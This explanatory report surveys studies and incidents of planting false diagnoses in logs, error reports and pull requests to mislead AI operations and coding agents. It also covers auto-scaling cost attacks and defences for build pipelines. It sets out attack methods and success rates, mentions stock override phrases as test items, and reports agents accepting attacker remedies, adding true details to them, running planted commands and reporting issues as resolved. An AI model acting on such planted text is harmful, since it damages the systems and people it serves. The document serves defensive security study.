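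The agent in the example first checked measurements of network errors, dropped data and memory use. In its fifth step, it fetched the web server's logs and found the planted text. It then looked at traces and finally proposed the attacker's upgrade as the solution. The agent accepted the planted text even though no genuine log would have contained such advice in place of a username.

Because the attacker triggers the alert, they can invent a cause that fits it. For example, they can pair a flood of missing-page errors with a false explanation of why pages are unreachable. Even without inside access, they can often find out which server software the site runs and mention it to make the explanation more believable.

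### 180 trials on three applications

The main experiment used AIOpsLab, a standard test environment for operations agents, and three sample applications: a social network, an online shop for astronomy equipment and a hotel booking service. The researchers attacked two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, while Flash also supervises the workflow and can take past failures into account. They tested each design with GPT-4o and with GPT-4.1.

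The attacker tried to cause one of three harmful repairs: adding a hostile software source, rolling a program back to a version with a known vulnerability, or weakening a security setting. Together with the other test conditions, this made 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations. The researchers ran each combination five times on freshly installed machines, and the attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 trials.

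| Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Social network | 97% |
| Astronomy shop | 92% |
| Hotel booking | 82% |
| ReAct agent | 91% |
| Flash agent | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Add a hostile software source | 88% |
| Weaken a setting | 88% |
| Return to a vulnerable version | 93% |

Going back to an old version probably worked best because engineers often do exactly that when something breaks.

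A trial counted as a success if the agent's final remedy matched the attacker's. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether they matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 runs they checked by hand. The 90% is therefore the rate at which agents recommended or chose the harmful remedy. It doesn't account for engineers rejecting the recommendation or permissions blocking the remedy.

The set-up also helped the attacker because the applications had no fault of their own for the agent to find, which left few alternatives to the attacker's explanation. The correct answer was that somebody was sending bad requests. In a system with a real fault, the agent would also find genuine evidence of that fault, and the attack might work less often.

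The attack didn't depend on an alert. In a further test, the researchers started the most resistant combination, Flash with GPT-4.1, without telling it of any incident, and asked it to look for anomalies. The attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs. (The text of the paper describes the goal of this test as a return to an old version, while its table lists the hostile software source.)

### Open commands failed

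For comparison, Pasquini and colleagues replaced the false explanation with ten well-known injection phrases, such as a demand to ignore earlier instructions or an invitation to play a character without rules. They kept the harmful repair and used the combination that had been easiest to attack, with the model's external safeguards turned off. None of the attempts worked. The agent called the text malicious in 53.6% of runs and sometimes suggested countermeasures. It ignored the text in 42.9% and ran out of steps in the remaining 3.6%.

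These percentages fit 28 runs, although ten phrases tried three times each should make 30. Even with no successes in 28 runs, the true success rate could be around 10%, but that is far below the 96% for GPT-4o in the main experiment.

The false diagnosis gave a plausible cause and lacked any suspicious phrase. Either change could explain its success, and we can't tell from the comparison which mattered more. A trial of the harmful repair alone, with no explanation and no suspicious phrase, would have separated the two effects.

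Tools that detect injected text also did badly. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed every false diagnosis, and DataSentinel, a research detector, caught 15%. All three look for attempts to take over the model, and a false diagnosis doesn't have to contain one.

### Why some attacks failed

The hotel application had the lowest success rate because of how it recorded requests. The attacker could get text only into its traces, and only as part of a web address. Web addresses can't contain spaces and some punctuation, so software replaces these characters with codes. The agent saw a distorted version of the explanation and often ignored it. This protection was accidental, and it still let the attack through 82% of the time. (A separate breakdown of the failures lists 13 for this application, which would make the rate 78%.)

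The astronomy shop produced a lot of telemetry that outsiders couldn't influence, so the agent sometimes finished without reading a planted entry. Each 100 requests left about 5.5 planted records there, compared with about 22 in the hotel application. The attack still worked more often on the shop, so how easily the agent can read the planted text seems to matter more than how many copies there are.

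In other failed attacks, the agent noticed that something was wrong. GPT-4.1 did this more often than GPT-4o, and the researchers think stronger models are better at spotting entries that are malformed or contain advice that doesn't belong there. Still, 82.2% of the attacks on Flash with GPT-4.1 succeeded.

### How agents made the false diagnosis more convincing

The agents often added true details to the attacker's explanation. In the worked example, the planted text mentioned only the type of web server. The agent looked up the exact version on the machine, then wrongly reported that this version was too old to support the current encryption settings.

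The agent treated the attacker's theory as the answer and then collected facts that fitted it. It probably looked for supporting evidence because a good incident report cites some, and it had the system access to find it. An engineer who receives the report may not realise that the central claim came from a stranger's web request.

This weakens human approval as a safeguard. An engineer checking the report will probably start with the version number, because it is easy to verify, and find that it is correct. To catch the error, they would have to trace the explanation back to the original log entry. Many people dealing with a flood of errors in the middle of the night would click approve without doing that. Pasquini and colleagues didn't test this on engineers, so we don't know how many would approve.

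### Tests on newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were already old when the AIOpsDoom paper appeared at USENIX Security in 2026. The best test on newer models is *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), which gave eight models a set of cloud logs and error reports in April 2026. The agent could read the records and issue commands, which the test software intercepted without running. Thirty-two hostile records each contained a command, usually presented as the official fix for an error, and ten other records were harmless.

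The table gives the results when the prompt allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems. There were 160 trials with hostile records for each model and 50 with harmless ones.

| Model | Issued the planted command word for word | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command after a harmless record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
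| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The two Claude models were the most resistant, but the last two columns change the picture somewhat. Sonnet never issued the planted command, yet it issued some other dangerous command in about a fifth of the hostile trials and in none of the harmless ones. The hostile text had therefore influenced it. Of the 25 hostile trials in which Opus issued a dangerous command, 14 involved the planted one. Opus also issued dangerous commands in 18% of the harmless trials, which is worrying in its own right for an agent with access to a live system. (Shah identified dangerous commands by matching patterns, and hadn't validated the patterns.)

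Detecting an attack didn't always prevent harm. Sonnet flagged an injection in 72% of the hostile trials, and Opus in 80%. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected that a command would send data to a suspicious address, but it only removed the address and issued the rest of the command, which changed a production setting.

Wording also affected the results here. GPT-4o resisted an entry explicitly presented as an override in all five trials, but followed one that cited an invented company procedure in all five. The overall attack success rate against GPT-4o was 52.5%, much lower than the 96% in the AIOpsDoom experiment, but Shah counted an attack as successful only if the first dangerous command matched the attacker's exactly, whereas Pasquini and colleagues accepted any equivalent remedy.

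Telling the agent to report its findings without fixing anything reduced the planted commands to 2% of trials or less for every model except Llama, which still issued them in 30%. It also prevents automatic repair. Shah measured only commands, so an agent that obeyed could still have put the attacker's remedy in its report, where an engineer might act on it.

Two smaller tests also suggest that crude attacks tend to fail. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) found that strangers could write nearly 15,000 characters into OpenClaw's logs, which the agent reads when its user asks for help with a problem. The agent detected the researchers' text and warned them about it, and the developers soon fixed the flaw. In *TriFleetRCA* (2026), a Qwen model from Alibaba resisted a poisoned runbook (a set of repair instructions) that openly told it to ignore its instructions and delete part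 of the system. The researchers warn that subtler text describing deletion as standard practice would get past their filter.

By December 2026 the leading developers had released stronger models than any in Shah's test. These may well be more resistant, as newer models have been in other tests of prompt injection. But much of that progress is in refusing instructions planted in text, and a model that does this very well can still accept a false diagnosis from an untrusted source.

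### Attacks on live products

Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes an early version of the attack against Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, which can summarise logs for customers. An attacker could send a web request with instructions in one of its headers (metadata sent with the request). When the customer later asked the assistant about the log entry, its summary could include a link to a phishing page. The customer wouldn't see the attacker's text without opening the entry's details. Google confirmed the finding in January 2025 and had fixed it by early March by no longer displaying clickable links in log summaries. This stopped the phishing route, but the assistant presumably still read the attacker's text.

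In 2026 Tenet Security demonstrated two attacks on agents that could take actions as well as summarise. The first, Agentjacking, used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from applications. Sentry's customers put a key in the public code of their websites so that visitors' browsers can report errors, and anyone can copy the key and submit a false report. Tenet's reports contained a section that looked like Sentry's own advice on resolving the error. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the open errors, the agent read the report and ran the attacker's code on the developer's machine.

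The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports an 85% success rate in controlled tests on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and says that Tenet found 2,388 organisations with the exposed set-up. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) also reports that more than 100 agents acted on false errors, and that the code ran at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers, so some of the testing seems to have reached machines outside Tenet. Sentry added a filter for one specific text but called the underlying problem "technically not defensible". That description is reasonable, because a service that accepts error reports from every visitor's browser can't easily tell a real error from an invented one.

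Tenet presented the second attack, GhostJacking, at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026. SC Media reports that it worked against agents connected to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry. In the Cloudflare version, the attacker sends a request that a company's firewall blocks as hostile. The firewall records the request, including a header that the attacker has disguised as output from a security scanner. When an analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent reads the header and changes the company's DNS settings, which direct its web traffic and email, to point to the attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* adds that the agent then reports the issue as resolved.

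The firewall worked as intended in this attack, and the company was exposed only because an agent that reviewed the firewall's logs could also change the company's DNS settings. In the Sentry version, Sentry's own AI analyzed the false errors first, and the coding agent then relied on that analysis. The agents attacked in AIOpsDoom also made a false diagnosis more credible, by adding true details to it, but in the Sentry version one AI system made the diagnosis more credible to another.

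Churchill (2026), in *The firewall blocked the attack*, cites VentureBeat's figures that GhostJacking succeeded in nine of ten attempts on one coding agent and that 48 organisations had the exposed set-up. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Churchill goes too far in calling this a "live pattern with names attached", because having the exposed set-up doesn't mean an organisation has been attacked.

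In all these cases, a person asked the agent to look at the logs or errors. Nobody appears to have published a successful telemetry injection against Azure SRE Agent or AWS DevOps Agent, so an attack on those products is hypothetical.

### The ransomware demonstration

In August 2026, the security company Straiker showed how much damage an unrestricted remediation agent could do. *Escape from Pod 9* (Arrucha, 2026) describes a fictional online coffee shop that ran on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, which are packaged programs that share a machine but are supposed to stay separate. An agent built on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, monitored the shop and repaired it without asking anyone.

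The attacker made one failed login attempt, with a forged monitoring record in the username field. The record described a broken monitoring component, gave several supporting measurements, and included a remedy. When the agent reviewed failed logins, it accepted the record as genuine and deployed a malicious workload to replace the supposedly broken component. The workload had enough privileges to break out of its container and take over the host machine, where Straiker's ransomware encrypted the shop's files and replaced its home page with a ransom demand.

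The agent noticed that the shop was down and tried to restore it. The ransomware undid each repair for 20 minutes and then stopped, as Straiker had designed it to.

Straiker built both the target and the attack, and left out the usual protections. The agent had permission to create any kind of workload, and the cluster had no admission checks, rules that reject dangerous workloads before they start. Nobody filtered the logs or approved the agent's changes. Arrucha acknowledges all of this and blames the agent's configuration rather than Bedrock or the model. Any one of several common controls would have stopped the takeover, even if the agent had accepted the forged record as real.

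The agent's prompt may also have helped the attacker. According to Arrucha, the agent found exactly what its prompt described, a login error next to a health record, and followed its instructions to apply the remedy. If the operator's prompt told the agent to look for such a record and act on it, the attacker had much less persuading to do than in the AIOpsDoom trials. Arrucha describes one successful attack and gives no success rate.

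The demonstration therefore gets the grade "shown in a test system". It is good evidence that a single web request can be enough for an attack when an agent has unlimited power over a cluster. It doesn't support Arrucha's statement that the same pattern exists in every organisation that gives autonomous agents access to infrastructure. AWS DevOps Agent, for example, asks an operator to approve each change. Straiker sells protection against such attacks, so its broader claims deserve some caution.

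### Hiding an intrusion from a security assistant

Security teams use language models to sort through logs for signs of attack. An intruder can try to influence the model by adding text to the same request that carries out the intrusion, since the security system will probably log the whole request. Here the intruder wants the model to overlook something, as with the manipulated code reviews described earlier.

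Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They tried four kinds of planted text: a direct order to ignore instructions, a false claim of authority (such as a note from a security administrator), a fake end of the log followed by a harmless verdict, and an order made to look like encoded data. The model had to classify events, summarise them or recommend a response, either with no defence or with one of three defences. This gave 48 conditions, each with 200 artificial log entries, of which 120 recorded attacks.

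Direct orders never got an attack classified as harmless, and text that looked encoded failed at every task. The other two methods worked much better. The table shows the most successful method for each task, first without a defence and then with the strictest defence, which limited the model to a fixed set of answers.

| Task | No defence | Strictest defence |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an event | 68% (false authority) | 33% (false authority) |
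| Summarise an event | 96% (forged structure) | 38% (forged structure) |
| Recommend a response | 39% (forged structure) | 20% (false authority) |

Pandey and Bhujang report that the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with the strictest defence. Those averages include the two methods that rarely or never worked. An attacker who knew the best method for each task would have averaged 68% without a defence and 30% with the strictest one.

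Summaries were the easiest to corrupt because a summary can mislead the reader without stating anything false. Corrupted summaries seldom explicitly called an attack harmless. More often they left it out or described it mildly, so a program that checked for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them. A recommendation counted as corrupted if it advised taking no action against a real attack.

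The study tested only one old model, without tools, on artificial logs. But it supports the AIOpsDoom result with a different task and different researchers. In both studies, the model resisted direct orders but was misled by text that looked plausible in a log. The study also gives another reason to be cautious about simulation, because a simulated analyst calibrated on earlier publications predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time in classification without a defence, when the real rate was zero.

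### Whether anyone has done this for real

No public report describes a real attacker who used false telemetry to mislead a remediation agent. The nearest cases involve other kinds of text. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), Google's Mandiant responded in March 2026 to attacks by TeamPCP, the group that altered Trivy's action, and found that the group had used prompt injection against coding assistants and AI-based security scanners. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google and the security company Forcepoint searched public web pages and found hostile instructions, some of them meant to destroy files or steal keys. Google saw malicious injections increase by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

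The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that attackers aren't trying. Nakibly and Babo could search GitHub for planted text because issues and comments there are public, but outsiders can't search a company's private logs. The company itself might also fail to recognise a successful attack, because its records would show that an alert fired, the agent found a cause and the repair went through. If the repair later turned out to be harmful, staff would probably assume the agent had made a mistake. They would find the attacker's text only if someone checked the original log entries before the system deleted them.

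## Attacks on auto-scaling and other automatic triggers

An attacker may not need to mislead an agent at all, because setting off an automatic response can do harm by itself. If extra traffic makes a system add machines, anyone who can send traffic can spend the owner's money. If every new issue starts a pipeline agent, so can anyone with a GitHub account. (An attacker may also set off an alert just to wake an agent that will read false logs.)

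Researchers call this denial of wallet, or economic denial of sustainability. The service may keep working throughout the attack while the bill grows.

### How an auto-scaler decides

An auto-scaler orders more machines only after a measurement has stayed above its threshold for a set time. The new machines usually take a few minutes to start. The scaler removes them only after the measurement has stayed low for a set time.

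Kubernetes scales in two layers. It first adds pods, which are small groups of containers running copies of the application, and then adds nodes, the virtual machines that the pods run on. It calculates the number of pods it needs as

current pods × measured use ÷ target use, rounded up.

If ten pods run at 90% processor use and the target is 50%, the scaler would increase them to 18. It ignores differences of up to 10% of the target, so it would leave the number of pods unchanged while processor use is between 45% and 55%.

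Autoscalers are designed to remove capacity more slowly than they add it, in case the traffic comes back. *Kubernetes Autoscaling* (Ben David and Bremler-Barr) found that Google's Kubernetes service waited one minute before adding pods, five before removing them, and another ten before removing idle nodes. The customer pays for the nodes during that wait. The scaling formula also does not consider who sent the traffic. *SPARK* (2026) criticises earlier work on auto-scaling for concentrating on performance and neglecting ways to tell legitimate from malicious traffic.

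### The yo-yo attack

The main measurements predate AI agents and involve no language model. Amazon had recommended auto-scaling as a defence against distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many computers flood a site with requests. The extra machines would absorb the flood, so the victim would lose money but stay online. *DDoS attack on cloud auto-scaling mechanisms* (Bremler-Barr, Brosh and Sides, 2017) showed that an attacker could both disrupt the service and cause financial loss with less traffic.

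In a "yo-yo" attack, the attacker sends a burst of requests until the extra machines are running, stops until the scaler has removed them, and starts again. The site is slow at the start of each burst, and the owner pays for idle machines after it ends. The attacker can track the scaler's state from outside by measuring the site's response time.

*DDoS and Cloud Auto-Scaling Mechanism*, a thesis by Cohen Gadol (2016; also known as Sides), works through an example. A shop's site normally runs on ten machines, and each burst of attack traffic adds twice the usual traffic. The scaler reacts after one minute and the new machines take two more to start, so the attacker sends traffic for three minutes. Removing the extra machines also takes three minutes, so the full cycle lasts six. In each cycle, the site is overloaded for three minutes and the owner pays for 20 extra machines for five.

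| | Constant flood | Yo-yo attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time the attacker is active | 100% | 50% |
| Average extra machines | 200% | 200% × 5/6 ≈ 167% |
| Average extra load per machine | about 0% | 200% × 3/6 = 100% |

A scaler that added one machine at a time would be less affected, with about 100% extra machines and 30% extra load. Cohen Gadol also ran the attack on Amazon's cloud against a small test server, and the machine count and response times followed the pattern the model predicted.

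In tests on Kubernetes, where pods start in seconds, this attack slowed the site only modestly but still raised the victim's bill. Ben David and Bremler-Barr ran it on Google's cloud with bursts of 20 times the normal traffic, sent for ten minutes out of every 30. The cluster grew from 4 nodes to 32. On average, the attack added five times the normal number of nodes, compared with seven times for a constant flood that used three times as much traffic. Each unit of attack traffic therefore cost the victim about twice as much as in the flood. In a later summary, Bremler-Barr and Czeizler (2023) report that the attack slowed response time by 15% on Kubernetes and 66% on ordinary virtual machines.

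The evidence grade is "shown on a live product". Real attackers often send floods in waves, but Cohen Gadol did not know whether they time the waves to exploit auto-scaling. They may use waves only to attack several targets in turn.

A strictly regular attack is also easy to spot on a graph. In *Exploiting Kubernetes Autoscaling for Economic Denial of Sustainability*, Chamberlain, Zheng and colleagues (2025) therefore tested an attacker who sent a two-minute burst only when the system was scaling down and still had at least five units of computing power running. The table shows the units charged over an hour when the customers' own traffic was bursty.

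| Attack strength | Billed by the minute | Billed on a running hourly average |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 11.0 | 5.7 |

The strongest attack multiplied the per-minute bill by 2.6, but when customers' requests arrived at random, it did about 40% less economic damage per unit of attack power than the weakest. The small differences in these results deserve little weight. Under a third billing method, based on the hour's peak, the weakest attack seemed to reduce the charge from seven units to six, presumably because of chance variation between hours.

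### What each burst costs

A simple model shows why short bursts are efficient:

cost to the victim = extra machines × hours they keep running × hourly price.

As a hypothetical example, suppose six minutes of attack traffic causes the scaler to add 20 machines, which run for 24 minutes at $0.50 an hour each. One burst costs the victim 20 × 0.4 × $0.50 = $4. In a yo-yo attack that repeats the burst every half hour, the victim pays $192 a day for 4.8 hours of attack traffic. A constant flood that kept the same machines running would cost the victim $240 a day but require 24 hours of traffic, so the yo-yo attack causes 80% of the financial damage with 20% of the traffic.

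### Running up an agent's bill

The equivalent for an agent that runs on every issue is

cost to the victim = events × tokens per run × price per token.

A token is the unit of text that model providers charge for, often a short word or part of one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an outsider opens 500 issues and each triggers a run that uses 100,000 tokens. At a price of $4 per million tokens, the project pays $200. In practice, providers charge more for output than for input, and an agent may resend the whole conversation to the model at every step.

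In GitInject, Isbarov and colleagues tested such an attack by submitting a pull request with a 65,536-character description, GitHub's maximum, designed to elicit a very long response. The attack succeeded in all five runs in each of the four providers' workflows, which used Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 (in both Codex and Cline) and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus had resisted every other GitInject attack the researchers tried on it. They point out that this attack prompts the agent to keep working, whereas the others prompt it to do something outside its task.

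For Opus, reading the description once costs about $0.11 and writing the longest permitted response costs $0.80, for a total of $0.91. The measured cost was $1.11 because Anthropic's action resubmits the conversation at every step. When the model refused, the run still cost $0.32, about the price of reading the description three times. A more resistant model would therefore reduce the bill by about 70%, but the project would still pay for the model to read the text before refusing.

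Isbarov and colleagues project that 100 such pull requests would cost $32 to $111 and use 400 minutes of runner time. They didn't run this campaign, and GitHub might throttle it. The path counts as "shown on a live product", but the demonstrated damage is so small that a company would hardly notice it, though a volunteer paying for the model personally might. The two stolen model keys that Wiz followed cost their owners far more. Attacks on an agent that works for hours on each event, as some repair bots may, would cost the victim more than attacks on a review agent.

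An outsider might also be able to get the project's shared API key suspended. Providers log requests that break their content rules and may suspend a key after enough violations. The outsider could trigger this by repeatedly submitting forbidden material in pull requests, and the maintainers might mistake the failed reviews for a temporary fault. For legal and ethical reasons, Isbarov and colleagues didn't test this attack, so it is hypothetical. They rate its severity as low because the pull requests would be conspicuous and nobody outside the provider knows how many violations lead to suspension.

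### When a model sets the capacity

Researchers have started using language models as auto-scalers. *ORACL* (Bai, Islam et al., 2026) converts a system's measurements into a written description, with labels such as "low" and "high" because language models handle small numerical differences poorly. The model identifies a likely cause of any slowdown and recommends a change in capacity, which other software checks and applies. Bai and colleagues report 15% more accurate diagnoses than the best earlier models and a 6% improvement in service quality over short periods.

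An outsider could try to make a language model that controls scaling expand the wrong part of a system by sending traffic that makes that part look like the bottleneck. If the model's input also included text from logs, the outsider could plant text there that suggests a false cause. Both attacks are hypothetical, since nobody appears to have published a test of an attack on a language model in this role.

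Two simulations attack older kinds of machine learning that do similar work. In *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) slightly altered the measurements that reached a scaler trained by trial and error. This changed 20.9% of its decisions but added little cost. Without the attack, the scaler already cost 32 units more than a standard Kubernetes-style controller, and the attack raised the difference only to 37. The simulated attacker could change the scaler's measurements without changing the real load, which an outsider who can only send traffic can't do.

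*Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Fog Computing Resource Provisioning Through Proactive Hardening* (2026) describes an attack on a model that classifies incoming work and assigns it to virtual machines. The attacker first probes the model to find the boundaries between its categories, then submits work designed to be misclassified and sent to weak machines, to overload them until they drop critical jobs. The paper proposes defending the model by training it on examples of such work.

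Khilji and colleagues say that auto-scalers trained by trial and error aren't used in production at scale, so for now these attacks have few real targets. An outsider can also exploit an ordinary threshold-based scaler more easily in one respect, because its response to traffic is predictable.

### Controllers that undo each other's changes

A cloud system can have several automatic controllers, each with its own measurements and delays. Even the two layers of Kubernetes scaling "operate as largely independent control loops", according to *An SLO Driven and Cost-Aware Autoscaling Framework for Kubernetes* (2025). *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) cites a survey of 60 studies that found the main unsolved problems in machine-learned scaling were outdated measurements and slow responses. By the time a change takes effect, the load that prompted it may be gone.

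Adding a remediation agent could make this worse. Suppose a burst of traffic causes the auto-scaler to add 20 machines. The burst ends, and a cost alert starts the agent, which finds the machines idle and lowers the maximum size of the group. When the next burst arrives, the scaler can't add enough machines and the site slows down. A performance alert starts the agent again, and it raises the maximum. An attacker who kept this going would repeatedly slow the site and make the company pay for idle machines and the agent's investigations.

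This path is hypothetical, as no public experiment shows an outsider making a remediation agent and an auto-scaler work against each other. Bremler-Barr and Czeizler measured a simpler conflict in their "tandem" attack, which used two AWS services that scale at different speeds. Lambda runs short programs on request and scales almost immediately, while the database DynamoDB takes several minutes. During a burst, many Lambda programs started, failed to write to the overloaded database, and still cost money. After the burst, the database stayed scaled up for a long time. With the attacker active 30% of the time, the error rate rose by 8%, and the extra database cost was about as high as under a constant flood.

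Each service in that test worked as designed. The same could be true of an agent and a scaler, so testing them separately wouldn't reveal the problem. The simplest precaution is probably to let only one of them change a given setting. If the agent must be able to change the scaler's limits, the operator can require it to wait between changes and to get a person's approval before reversing a recent one.

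### Limits, and the service they cost

Setting a maximum number of machines caps the bill. It also limits how many real customers the site can serve, and Cohen Gadol warns that it can turn a financial attack into a denial of service. The system in *Automatic Adjustment of HPA Parameters and Attack Prevention in Kubernetes* (2026) lowers the maximum from five pods to one during an attack, and tries to protect real visitors by sending hostile scans to separate decoy pods that don't scale. This protection depends on how well the software can distinguish hostile traffic from real visitors. Ben David and Bremler-Barr's detector of yo-yo attacks was about 94% accurate in the laboratory, but it had to observe three full cycles, which would take 90 minutes at the timing they used.

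A longer cool-down period can help keep a scaler stable and leaves capacity ready for the next burst, but the owner pays for the extra machine time. Khilji and colleagues found that a simple threshold scaler using ten-second-old measurements swung between its minimum and maximum size even without an attack, while a controller with a five-minute wait before removing machines and a 10% tolerance stayed stable. In the invented example above, keeping the 20 machines for a full hour would raise the cost of each burst from $4 to $10. An attacker could then cause the full $240 of daily damage with only 2.4 hours of traffic.

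Chamberlain and colleagues made the scaler skip half of its decisions at random so that an attacker couldn't predict it. This reduced the normal bill by about 9% and lost very few requests, but under the strongest attack the bill was 1% higher than with ordinary scaling.

Rate limits work best near the point where requests enter the system. Bremler-Barr and Czeizler recommend limiting Lambda to the rate the database can handle, which avoids paying for running functions that are bound to fail. The system still rejects or delays requests above that rate, including those from real customers.

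Neither restricting a pipeline agent's tools nor removing stored credentials prevented GitInject's billing attack. Only filtering who could start the agent prevented it, but the filter also denied automatic reviews to new contributors. Checking a description's length before calling the model would make each attack cheaper for the victim, but maintainers would have to write that check themselves.

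A daily spending cap limits the loss but gives the attacker a way to switch the agent off. With a hypothetical cap of $50, about 45 pull requests at $1.11 each would use up the day's budget. The project must then either hold every later pull request until the next day or merge some without the usual review. Holding them is safer, since an attacker might exhaust the budget to get a bad change past the reviewer. A per-account limit helps against an attacker using one account, but accounts are free, so it makes sense to reserve part of the budget for maintainers and established contributors.

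Remediation agents need limits too. Bilal and colleagues propose a budget for what an agent may do at each level of autonomy, enforced outside the agent. If that budget blocks new investigations after a certain number of alerts, an attacker can use it up with trivial faults before causing a serious one. Grouping repeated alerts into one investigation would save money without shutting the agent down, as long as a different or more serious alert can still start a new investigation.

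## Defences for AI agents in build pipelines

A maintainer can interrupt an attack on a pipeline agent by limiting who can start the agent, what it reads, which tools and credentials it holds, or what happens to its output. Isbarov and colleagues compared several of these measures by repeating their GitInject attacks with different defences switched on. They used nine of the eleven attacks, omitting the two that arrive through issues because the defences act only on pull requests. To measure how the defences affected ordinary work, they also gave the agent five review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing outdated documentation. They ran each attack and each task five times.

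| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything |
| Don't store the checkout credential | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Four distorted reviews, theft of the Gemini API key, running up the bill |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Four distorted reviews, running up the bill |
| Remove Markdown files from the checkout | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Token theft and a distorted review through the pull request's description, running up the bill |
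| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything, except that the agent can't merge |
| Inexpensive combination (credential, tools and Markdown) | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | A distorted review through the description, running up the bill |
| Accept only trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this test |
| Inexpensive combination plus trusted authors | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this test |

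Isbarov and colleagues recommend combining restricted tools with the removal of the Markdown files as a baseline for projects that want automatic reviews of outsiders' work. The agent completed one fewer task with either measure alone and also with both together, so the two measures probably interfere with the same task.

The author filter alone stopped the same nine attacks as the full combination and lost one fewer task. But all nine attacks came from accounts outside the trusted list, which the filter blocks by design. It wouldn't stop an attacker who had stolen a trusted account, and the wfx-loot attacker had thousands of stolen accounts. It also wouldn't disarm a hostile configuration file merged before the filter was in place. The other three measures would still offer some protection in both cases, which is the best reason to keep them.

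The researchers apparently reused the same attacks against each defence, so the zero success rates may not hold against a real attacker who adapts to the defence. Five failed runs also can't rule out an attack that works occasionally.

### Who may start the agent

GitHub records each author's relationship to a repository, such as owner, member or collaborator, and a workflow can check this before it starts the agent. If the workflow refuses all outsiders, newcomers get no automatic review. The loss of one task in five probably understates this problem for an open-source project, because most of the tasks presumably came from trusted accounts. The filter would have blocked every task submitted by an outsider.

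Many projects have no such check. Wang and colleagues found 881 workflows with a path from outsiders' text to an agent or a sensitive script, of which 362 (41.1%) had an effective guard. In 335 of these, the guard was built into the AI action. Only 56 had a condition added by the maintainers, including 29 that had both kinds. Maintainers evidently rely on the action's built-in protection, so safe defaults in a few popular actions would probably do more good than advice to thousands of maintainers.

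The true figure may be even lower than 41.1%, because Wang and colleagues judged the guards by reading workflow files, and a guard that looks sound in the file can still fail when it runs. Until early 2026, for example, the Claude Code Action's check for write access let through any GitHub App, including one that a stranger had registered.

Besides checking who triggered it, a workflow should check who wrote the text that the agent is about to read, and whether that person has changed it since the trigger. In GitLost, an automation assigned a stranger's issue, and the assignment started the agent. A check on who triggered the workflow could have passed, because the automation belonged to the organisation.

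### What the agent reads

Removing Markdown files from the checkout defeats the GitInject configuration-file attacks because the agent never loads the attacker's instructions, but it also prevents the agent from reviewing documentation changes. The rule covers only the file types in use when it was written. Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from TOML files, and the Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test these as attack routes, but a rule about Markdown would leave them open. Vendors decide which files configure their agents, and the list grew during the study. Loading all of the agent's configuration from the base branch avoids some of this guesswork, provided the vendor's software does it for every kind of file.

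Marking untrusted text is a less restrictive defence. The software puts the text between special markers or alters it throughout, for instance by inserting an unusual character between words, and tells the model to treat marked text as data and not obey it. Microsoft researchers call this "spotlighting". A related method, StruQ, trains the model to take instructions from only one part of its input.

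Marking untrusted text takes little effort and doesn't block anyone, but it works only if the model respects the marks. Wang and colleagues point out that the same model reads both the warning and the hostile text. Marking also has to cover every source, and Microsoft's Azure DevOps server left some unmarked.

Two kinds of attack would get past even perfect marking of untrusted text. An attacker could put instructions in a configuration file, which the agent's software loads as the operator's own instructions and so wouldn't mark as untrusted. A bug report that falsely calls a security check obsolete could also still mislead the agent, even if the report is marked. Marking is worth having as an extra layer of defence, but it isn't a reason to give the agent more access.

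### Which tools and credentials it holds

The simplest measure in the table is a one-line setting, `persist-credentials: false`, which stops the checkout step from leaving the repository token on the runner's disk. It blocked three of the nine attacks without reducing the number of tasks completed. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses the standard checkout action, with or without an AI agent. A workflow that later pushes code has to supply the token at that step. The setting doesn't protect other secrets, such as the model's API key.

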